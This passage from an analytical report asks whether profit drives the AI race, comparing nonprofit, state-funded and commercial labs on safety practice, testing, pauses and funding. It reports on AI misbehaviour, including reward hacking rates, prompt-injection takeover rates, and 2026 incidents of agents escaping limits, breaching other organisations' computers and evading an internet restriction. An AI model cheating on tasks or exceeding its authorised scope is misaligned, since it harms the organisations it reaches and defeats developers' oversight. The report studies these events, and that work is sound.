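Grants also create some pressure because they run out. LawZero's first $30 million would have lasted until about the end of 2026, and LawZero named fundraising and computing strategy among its board's priorities for the coming year. A grant-funded lab doesn't need customers, but it needs to impress its next funder. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero as having "startup vibes" and wanting to grow quickly.

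### Full documentation and thin safety tests

All four groups that released models documented them unusually well. Ai2 published every stage of Olmo 3's development, including the data and intermediate versions. The Apertus team released its training code, its evaluation tools and the scripts for rebuilding its training data. Outsiders can check this work in ways they can't check models from the leading commercial labs, which keep their training data secret.

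The Swiss team also took precautions with its data, which probably made the model worse at some tasks. It left out text from websites that had told AI companies not to collect it, even when the text came from copies others had made before the sites objected. It filtered out personal information and toxic text, and used a training method that makes the model less likely to reproduce its training text word for word.

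Its safety test results were less impressive. One of the public tests it used, HarmBench, measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, including those that use tricks to get around its safeguards.

| Model | Who paid | Harmful requests it went along with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 10.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2 | 22.5% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public money | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.8% |

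The source of funding doesn't predict the order. Alibaba's model did best and Meta's did worst, with the two nonprofit models between them.

The Apertus team decided not to make its model resistant to such tricks, because anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it and remove the protection. That reason is fair, but the decision also saved the team a lot of work, and many users will never retrain the model. The team tested some dangerous topics by hand, including chemical and biological weapons, and found nothing that "would have warranted the delay of the model release". It ran its multilingual safety test in 12 languages, although it had trained the chat version in 149, and it acknowledged this shortcoming.

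The other groups reported about as much or less. Ai2 gives Olmo's scores on a set of standard safety tests. For BLOOM, Le Scao and colleagues report a preliminary study of social bias, which found little overall. They also report that the model scored as slightly more toxic than average in English on an outside benchmark. BigScience also wrote an ethical charter and a licence with 13 restrictions on use. Hardly any developers tested for dangerous capabilities in 2022, when BLOOM was released.

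Lack of money explains part of this. Black and colleagues found a mistake in their code too late to restart training, though it seems to have done no harm. They could also afford to run only some of their comparisons with GPT-3. A group on that budget can't pay experts to spend months looking for dangers. The profit motive doesn't explain this kind of corner-cutting, since more revenue would have reduced it.

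Academic rewards probably matter too. Researchers who create a new dataset are cited for it for years, but they get little credit for a safety test that finds nothing. The groups may have been thorough in the work their profession rewards, as companies are in the work their customers reward.

Weaker models also need less testing, and BLOOM was only about as accurate on the outside benchmark as the original GPT-3, which was then two years old.

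### Calm by choice or for lack of chips

The grant-funded groups released models less often than commercial labs and never matched the best ones. This could be because they had no profit motive, which would support the view that profit explains the race, but it could equally be because they had a seventieth of the computing power.

None of the four groups that released models reported leaving chips idle or holding back a finished model, as a group that had chosen to go slowly might have done. When new research showed that models learn more from longer training, BigScience trained BLOOM on another 25 billion tokens. Apertus was the largest job that Alps had ever run, and the team's first listed plan was to train larger models. A shortage of chips seems to have limited these groups more than a lack of ambition did.

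People who want to go faster also tend to leave. OpenAI was a nonprofit until it took investors' money to keep up with Google. By autumn 2023, at least three of BLOOM's contributors, including Teven Le Scao, were working for Mistral, a French company that sells language models. Those who stay in grant-funded research are disproportionately people who don't want to race or can't, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a rich nonprofit lab would do.

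LawZero may turn out differently. Bengio told the Guardian, as quoted by TRT World, that he hoped to persuade donors, governments or AI labs to fund training on the scale of current frontier models. He said a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the AI it monitors. If so, LawZero will have to speed up whenever the commercial labs do, even though it isn't seeking profit. That would be less worrying than ordinary racing if Scientist AI has no goals of its own, but nobody has yet shown this at scale.

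### What a public lab would have to do

A public lab could settle much of the argument if it met four conditions:

- It trains models as large as the leading companies' for several generations in a row. A single run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 70 times the computing power of Apertus.
- Nobody who owns, funds or runs it gets richer if it succeeds.
- Its funder doesn't mind much who gets there first. Otherwise the lab might race for its country, and the test would only replace one motive with another.
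- It announces in advance how long it will test each model, so that outsiders can see whether a rival's release shortens the tests.

If such a lab cut its testing short whenever a competitor launched something, the claim that racing requires a profit motive would be very hard to defend. If it kept to its testing schedule for years and still stayed near the frontier, that would be the best evidence so far that profit matters a great deal.

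LawZero comes closest among the planned projects. It has no shareholders, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it chose to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". But Canada and Germany have now promised it up to about seven times its starting funds. Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, presented the investment as a way to help Canadian industries compete, and her German colleague Karsten Wildberger spoke of technological sovereignty. Neither asked LawZero to hurry, but a government that wants its own AI has a reason to mind if another country succeeds first, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

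LawZero also probably lacks enough chips. Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will help it set up a dedicated computing centre. *Canadian sovereign AI*, a set of online notes, records that Hypertec committed up to 50,000 GPUs, about twelve times as many as Apertus used, but it isn't clear whether any are for LawZero. Even if LawZero had enough chips, a slower pace might reflect a harder problem, because it would be building a different kind of system from its rivals.

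Other public plans fund computers rather than labs. In April 2026 Canada launched a programme to build large public computing facilities for researchers and companies, according to Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026). In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. That many chips might be enough to train a frontier model, but many companies and research groups would share them.

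Governments also pay commercial labs directly. In 2024 Canada promised C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models, more than it later promised LawZero. The Government of Canada's announcement, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024), describes Canada as "staying ahead of the pack" in a global race for AI breakthroughs. A lab that depended on a funder with that aim could have a strong reason to race even without a profit motive.

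## How the labs compare on safety practice

Several organisations score or list what AI labs do about safety, but LawZero and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) have released too little to be graded. The other labs' results don't correspond to how they are funded. In the latest edition of the broadest index, Anthropic came first and the French company Mistral came last, though both have to sell their models to keep operating.

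### Who scores the labs, and on what

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, news reports and a survey sent to each company. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores.

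Other projects measure less:

- SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only safety frameworks. It looks at how a company identifies risks, what thresholds it sets, what it will do when a model crosses one, and who is responsible. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It has updated its ratings since, and the Future of Life Institute used its indicators to judge frameworks in 2026.
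- METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists the companies that have published a framework but doesn't grade them. At the end of 2025 its list had 12 companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic but not DeepSeek or SSI.
- The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives up to 100 points for what a company discloses about its main model, such as its training data, its risks and how people use it.

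*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all finished in the middle, although only the first two depend on selling AI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives. Market pressure therefore doesn't seem to determine how much labs disclose, even if it determines how fast they all develop AI.

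### The grades

The table gives the Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026. "Current harms" covers results on safety benchmarks and harm that has already happened, while "existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Lab | Revenue pressure? | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
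|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | No | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | No | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | No | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | Unclear | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
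| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | Not graded | | | | | | |
| Academic and nonprofit groups | No | Not graded | | | | | | |

xAI is hard to classify because Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026, so it has both customers and a rich parent. DeepSeek is easier. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, when High-Flyer was still paying for the lab.

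The four labs with revenue pressure average 1.54 on safety practice, and the four without it average 1.17. This difference comes entirely from Anthropic, without which the first average falls to 1.16. Because the gap depends on one company's history and beliefs, it shouldn't settle whether revenue pressure affects safety practice across the industry.

Comparing labs in similar circumstances is more informative. Zhipu depends on sales and Alibaba's AI group is backed by an online shopping business, but both work under Chinese rules and their scores differ by 0.01. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both American-owned and at the frontier, and their scores differ by 0.27. The American and Chinese pairs differ by more than a full grade, so a lab's country and its distance from the frontier seem to matter more here than who funds it.

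### Credit for disclosure

The five companies that answered the institute's survey all ranked above the four that didn't. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, but one indicator can't account for much of the gap. Companies with good practices are probably more willing to describe them.

Still, a lab that tested its models carefully but told nobody would score badly. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It also gives credit for symbolic steps. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Mistral have no safety framework, but they could raise their grades for safety frameworks by signing other organisations' commitments. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement against building superintelligence.

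This scoring probably favours labs that sell products. Corporate customers ask about security and reliability before signing a contract, so labs that want their business have to document much of this anyway. SSI has no such customers and discloses so little that it would get failing grades whatever it does in private. DeepSeek's F reflects poor results as well as limited disclosure, since it also did badly on public safety benchmarks and in the US government's tests.

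Labs' disclosures are also becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what the labs report.

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public tracker in late 2026 that runs 17 benchmarks on models from many companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's two best models were at 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, though Flash is one of Google's cheaper models.

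Google did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads. Attackers got control of its two Gemini 4 models about 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The worst result was for an open model from Nvidia, which they controlled 94.3% of the time. Nvidia makes its money from chips and gives that model away, much as Meta did with Llama.

Labs with revenue pressure did better on one of these tests, and a lab without it did better on the other. Gray Swan also has some ties to the companies it tests. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2024, and it developed some new benchmarks with Nvidia, although it says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

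### Shorter tests and a withdrawn promise

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed the pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

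OpenAI could be right that automated tests are faster, but they find only the problems somebody thought to look for. OpenAI's is the clearest reported case of a lab with revenue pressure cutting safety work to save time. But Google, which didn't need the money, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card within weeks of this.

Anthropic's best-known change was to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it removed a promise, made in 2023, to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Under the new version, it would consider a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while others went ahead wouldn't help anyone. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

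Anthropic's stated reason has nothing to do with sales. OpenAI's founders said much the same about Google in 2015, when they had no product. But by February 2026 Anthropic was earning more each month than it had in most of its earlier years, and a promise to stop would have put that income at risk, so its stated reason may be both sincere and financially convenient.

Other labs retreated as well as Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, while Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or effectively dropped their own pledges to pause. Google and Meta get most of their revenue from advertising, so if revenue pressure were the main cause, they should have found their promises easier to keep. The structural version of the profit-motive explanation therefore fits this episode better.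 Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that these voluntary rules began to weaken before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute quotes another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accusing companies of planning to release systems even if they were demonstrably unsafe. His accusation is harsher than the wording of Anthropic's policy, which replaces a duty to pause with a duty to consider pausing. The practical difference depends on what the company does when it has to decide whether to pause.

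In 2026 both companies also temporarily lost control of some of their agents. During tests and training, agents went beyond the limits their developers had set, and some got into other organisations' computers. Both companies were running increasingly capable agents in environments they hadn't secured well enough, and securing them better would have taken time.

### Pauses and a shelved model

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI paused training and most other work in which its most capable models use tools. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused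 its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

These pauses were costly, because computing power is the largest expense at both companies and they pay for it even when it's idle. The pauses also came after the damage was done. A more cautious lab would have made sure its agents couldn't escape before training them to be better at escaping.

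The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, since OpenAI had finished the model and planned to release it in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model. The extra time may have helped, since the new model rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, though cheating on a task isn't quite the same fault as exceeding an authorised scope.

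Sam Altman also gave safety as a reason for not listing OpenAI's shares in 2026. This makes sense, because a listed company has to explain a pause to shareholders who can sell the same day, and OpenAI had just paused its most important work twice. Waiting may also have been prudent financially, since the pauses would have made the company hard to sell to the public and it could still raise money privately.

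Of the labs with no need to sell, only Meta did anything comparable in 2026, delaying Muse for several months. SSI may have held models back too, but nobody outside the company knows. The most visible acts of restraint that year therefore came from the two labs with the most revenue to lose. This counts against the view that sales are the main obstacle to caution, though less strongly because those two labs also had the most visible accidents.

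### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic had to tell ordinary investors, under threat of lawsuits, how safety problems might affect their money. It went ahead with the listing in November.

By 2026, Anthropic was far richer than at the time of its first chatbot. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue alone at $16.8 billion and notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. With that much cash, Anthropic didn't need the next month's sales to survive.

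Anthropic's revenue pressure comes from the computing power it has promised to buy. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports commitments of $475 billion over the next decade, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Many of these costs are fixed, while Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and raise its risk of default under its financing agreements. Anthropic made these commitments to stay at the frontier and now has to keep growing to meet them, which makes a long pause much more expensive than in 2022.

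In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. The company also warned that AI systems, which now contribute to its research, might advance faster than it can evaluate and safeguard new models.

Yet Anthropic intends to rely on this kind of research. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without such self-improvement. He also found that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton business professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors to fund a race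 while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect the company from being sued later, so a long list of dangers doesn't prove that managers take them seriously. Anthropic's risk section filled 93 of 335 pages, while that of SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, filled 38 pages. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, but a prospectus covers risks to investors, so a catastrophe appears in it as something that could lower the value of the shares.

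The new shareholders can't do much to hurry Anthropic directly. The Los Angeles Times notes that they have no say in how the company is run, and Mowshowitz expects the founders to control it indefinitely through a special class of share. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has duties to others besides its shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this might make some investors pay less for the stock. Liang got similar protection at DeepSeek by taking investors' money without giving most of them votes.

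Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money for the next round of chips and to keep employees who are paid partly in stock. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has nevertheless kept arguing for a slower pace since the listing. Zvi reports that Amodei's second essay on the subject sets out what he wants from legislation and what Anthropic has already done on its own. A law that slowed every lab would cost Anthropic's shareholders much less than a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

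### Do customers make a lab more careful?

Sales may also give a lab a reason for care, because a lab with customers has more to lose from an accident.

Pressure from customers could be why OpenAI's and Anthropic's models rarely cheat on tasks. Companies that pay for AI agents don't want them to delete files, leak data or pretend to have finished a job. These customers would notice cheating and could switch to another provider. Two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so losing either would hurt the company. Anthropic also told investors that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it at significant expense. A lab with nothing on the market doesn't face that expense.

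Lawsuits matter too. Families have sued OpenAI, claiming that its chatbot encouraged their relatives' suicides, and the Future of Life Institute mentions a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety. But Meta's users pay it nothing. A company is exposed to lawsuits when it has many users and enough money to be worth suing, whether or not it needs the users' money. SSI has no users, and although DeepSeek has millions, an American court would presumably find it hard to collect from a Chinese company.

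The link between revenue and regulation is more direct. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a safety framework only if it has trained a model above a certain size and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including its affiliates' revenue. Google and Meta meet the revenue threshold because of their advertising, but a lab like SSI falls below it and so doesn't have to publish a framework, however powerful its model is.

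Other rules depend on a model's release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. If the law requires approval only for release, a lab that plans to build superintelligence in private could do most of its work before needing approval. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. That requirement could apply to such labs sooner if the White House counts them as frontier developers.

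So customers, courts and regulators give sellers some reasons to be careful that an insulated lab lacks. These reasons may not explain the grades, though, because the labs at the top also have the most dangerous models and the most people watching them. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. When Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. Any lab with a model like that would have to test it thoroughly and answer questions about it, even if it gave the model away.

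Mistral and Google DeepMind help to separate these explanations. Mistral has customers and works under the European Union's AI rules, but its models are well behind the frontier, and it came last. Google DeepMind has frontier models but doesn't need to sell them, and it came third, close behind OpenAI. Both results suggest that having a dangerous model makes a lab more careful, or at least better documented, than having customers does. xAI fits neither explanation. It sells access to fairly strong models but got an F, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Musk's priorities probably explain that better than xAI's finances or the strength of its models.

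The domain grades suggest another limit on what customers can do. Anthropic got B+ for information sharing and B− for current harms, but only D+ for existential safety, and OpenAI did no better there. Neither customers nor courts can easily punish a lab for a small chance of catastrophe, which was also the weakness of Zuckerberg's argument against a slowdown. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any frontier lab could bring public anger and strict regulation on the whole industry. It therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a company can spend on safety and still suffer for a competitor's mistake.

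## What drives a lab that does not need to sell

Donors funded early OpenAI, advertising funded Meta and a hedge fund funded DeepSeek. All three at times hurried when they did not need income from sales, so something else must have driven them. The usual explanations are fear of what a rival would do with the technology, scientific prestige, national rivalry and the desire for power.

Most founders probably have several of these motives at once, and their own accounts are weak evidence for any one of them. It is more useful to ask what would make each kind of lab race less. A lab that races for profit should race less if winning would not be profitable, or if it owns a large enough share of the likely winner. Labs with other motives would respond to different conditions.

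### Fear, fame, country and power

Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google, and Anthropic says that if careful labs paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In the race models, this fear of a rival winning is called enmity. Someone who fears a reckless or tyrannical rival has a reason to hurry even if winning earns nothing. But they should care a lot about who the rival is, and should slow down when a trustworthy lab takes the lead. The profit motive gives a company no such reason to slow down, because it loses the same sales to a careful rival as to a reckless one.

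No leading lab has yet stopped competing to make way for another, although OpenAI promised in 2018 that it would in some circumstances. Instead, people who distrusted existing labs have started new ones, as when people left OpenAI to found Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Each new lab gave the others one more rival to worry about. OpenAI and Anthropic both started before ChatGPT showed how much money a chatbot could make, which is good evidence that fear can start a race by itself, though the evidence would be more convincing if at least one founder had concluded that an existing lab deserved to win.

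The sociologist Robert Merton put prestige at the centre of scientific competition in 1957. A lab that wants prestige has to publish its results to get credit for them, while a lab that wants profit often has a reason to keep its methods secret. Profit seems to have displaced prestige as a motive at DeepMind, which published its work on Go and proteins but restricted its papers on generative AI once chatbots had become Google's business.

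DeepSeek still publishes. Liang said in a 2024 interview that open source "earns us respect" (ChinaTalk's translation) and that researchers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others build on their work. He also said that publishing cost DeepSeek nothing, so he wasn't giving up money for fame. SSI has published no research, so scientific credit is unlikely to be its motive, at least in the short run.

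Curiosity, which people often mention together with prestige, is a poor explanation for racing. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton in 2015 why he kept doing AI research that he expected governments to misuse, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". That explains why a person keeps working on something dangerous, but not why they hurry, because someone who only wants to know the answer can read it in a rival's paper.

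National rivalry rests on what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One country arms to protect itself, which frightens a second into doing the same, and both end up less safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that this is starting to happen between the United States and China, because some people believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first.

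National rivalry does not seem to drive American labs, which mostly compete with domestic labs and help foreign ones. OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google, and Meta spent years publishing model weights that anyone in China could download. Liang's patriotism is sincere as far as anyone can tell, but he gives his models to Americans too. He seems to want Chinese researchers to earn the world's respect, which is closer to seeking prestige than to fighting an arms race.

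National rivalry can still speed the labs up by giving governments a reason to regulate them lightly. Rendall and his co-authors cite the Trump administration's determination to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. They also quote Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta would benefit from light regulation whether or not he believed what he wrote.

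A founder who wanted power would give up money to keep control, and several founders have done so. Liang sold non-voting shares, presumably for less than voting shares would have fetched, and Sutskever turned down Meta's offer for SSI. Musk stopped funding OpenAI during a dispute over who would run it. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers think even a non-state actor could take over the world with superintelligence, and a founder who agreed would care much more about votes than dividends.

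But control is useful for almost any purpose, including going slowly. Without it, Liang couldn't refuse an investor who wanted faster releases. A better sign of founders' motives is whether they accept limits that others can enforce. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a high price, so they had a financial reason, as well as loyalty, to want him back. The profit motive therefore had some influence even in a dispute over power.

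### The Manhattan Project

The programme that built the first atomic bombs had nothing to sell. DuPont, the chemical company that built the programme's plutonium plant, took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs. Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

The people on the Manhattan Project worked about as fast as people can. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, later testified that the Secretary of War had told him to save even a single day wherever he could. Anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by a day had to telephone Groves directly. The Army also cut corners. It tested the first bomb in July 1945 without warning the people who lived nearby, mainly to keep the project secret.

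In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat describes how his reason for working on the atomic bomb disappeared. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, so Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

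Rotblat asked himself why the others stayed, since many had also joined because of Germany. He had talked to colleagues before he announced that he was leaving, and to others long afterwards:

- The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and to discuss how to use the bomb only after the test.
- Some thought that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives.
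- Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers.

He thought these people, who at least worried about the question, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide. His departure could hardly change their minds, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. Officers had also compiled a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviets, but he refuted the accusation.

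Fear of a rival started the project but wasn't needed to keep it going. By the time that fear had faded, the project had more than 100,000 workers and a new enemy, and it was close to a result. A lab founded to beat Google might likewise carry on after Google stopped being a threat. The Americans also spent part of the war racing a competitor who had given up. This mistake would be easier to make with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles.

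The comparison with the Manhattan Project has limits. Japan was still fighting, and scientists in a secret wartime laboratory couldn't easily resign and join a competitor, as AI researchers often do. The project shows that people can race and cut corners without a profit motive, but not that AI labs are doing so.

### How the cost of chips brings investors back

A lab can act out of fear, patriotism, or a desire for fame or power without having investors. But the labs that acted on these motives ended up with investors or a corporate parent, mainly because staying at the frontier is expensive.

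A decade ago, the most expensive training run cost less than $1 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to put the figure now at hundreds of millions, roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. These estimates are uncertain, and they include hardware costs only in proportion to how much of the hardware's life each run used.

The final training run is also a small part of a lab's costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final runs for models it released, and the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. A lab that follows can learn from the leader which ideas worked and skip many of the experiments. That helps explain how a hedge fund could support DeepSeek a little behind the frontier, even though it couldn't have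 paid for a lab at the frontier.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this pays for serving customers, which a lab with no product would avoid. But even if a lab spent only a tenth of that quarterly rate, the $137 million that OpenAI received from donors would last less than two weeks. High-Flyer's entire value in 2024, about $8 billion, would last two years, or little more than one if costs quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's have.

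Building the hardware takes even more money at once. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion before it opens, about five times the largest published total for SSI's fundraising. Even rich parent companies are running out of spare cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. A parent that has to borrow to build can't be as patient with a lab as one that has cash to spare.

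A lab that has outgrown its first source of money has to find someone richer, and that person usually wants something in return.

| Lab | Who paid at first | When it turned to outside capital | When it turned to products |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Venture investors, from 2010 | January 2014, sale to Google | 2023, merger with Google Brain and launch of Gemini |
| OpenAI | Donors, from December 2015 | March 2019, company with capped returns | 2020, paid access to GPT-3 |
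| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, from 2023 | June 2026, first outside round | Cheap paid access by 2024; agent products and higher prices in 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors, from 2024 | From the start; Nvidia in July 2026 | Not yet |

DeepMind, OpenAI and DeepSeek each made the change after a little over three years. This may be a coincidence with only three labs, and DeepMind already had ordinary investors when Google bought it. The time from new money to new products varied much more, from about one year for OpenAI's investors to nine for Google.

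Conditions followed in each case, from Google's refusal to let DeepMind go to the pressure on OpenAI and DeepSeek to earn more from users.

A lab might escape all this if ideas mattered more than chips. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) describes Sutskever's view that AI has left an age of scaling and entered an age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas. Liang similarly argued in 2024 that more investment doesn't mean more innovation, or the big companies would already have monopolised it. Both men have since raised billions of dollars, largely for computing power. They may still be right that ideas come first, but a lab needs a great many chips to use a good idea.

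The cost of chips explains who funds a lab, but not why the lab wants to do another training run. In most of these cases, the founders decided to compete for reasons other than profit, and that decision brought in people who wanted a profit. The profit motive then adds its own pressure, because a lab that owes investors a return, or has committed to buying chips for years ahead, can't easily go back to being small.

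### Marx and the potters

The cost of working at the frontier also depends on who else is there. OpenAI wanted thousands of chips in 2017 because Google already had them. The structural version of the profit-motive explanation builds on this fact.

Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One*, first published in 1867, that factory owners' overworking of children did not depend on the "good or ill will" of the individual owner. Competition subjected each owner to "external coercive laws". In a later chapter, Marx adds that competition forces a capitalist to keep expanding his capital merely to preserve it. He says the capitalist shares the miser's passion for wealth, but that it is a personal quirk in the miser and an effect of the system in the capitalist.

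His best evidence comes from the owners. In 1863, 26 firms that owned large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked for a law to limit children's working hours. They deplored the long hours but said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them. Anthropic's position in 2026 is similar. It withdrew its promise to pause alone, and its chief executive asked for legislation that would slow everyone.

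Marx also describes how the mill owners of Blackburn agreed to shorten their working hours in 1871. The richer owners used the pause in production to expand at the expense of the smaller ones, who then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day. Even a law achieves little if nobody enforces it. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but paid for no officials to carry them out, and factories went on working children day and night.

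Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much by going faster. Requiring every lab in the model to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54% if they kept racing, and to about 4% if a common rule also set their speed.

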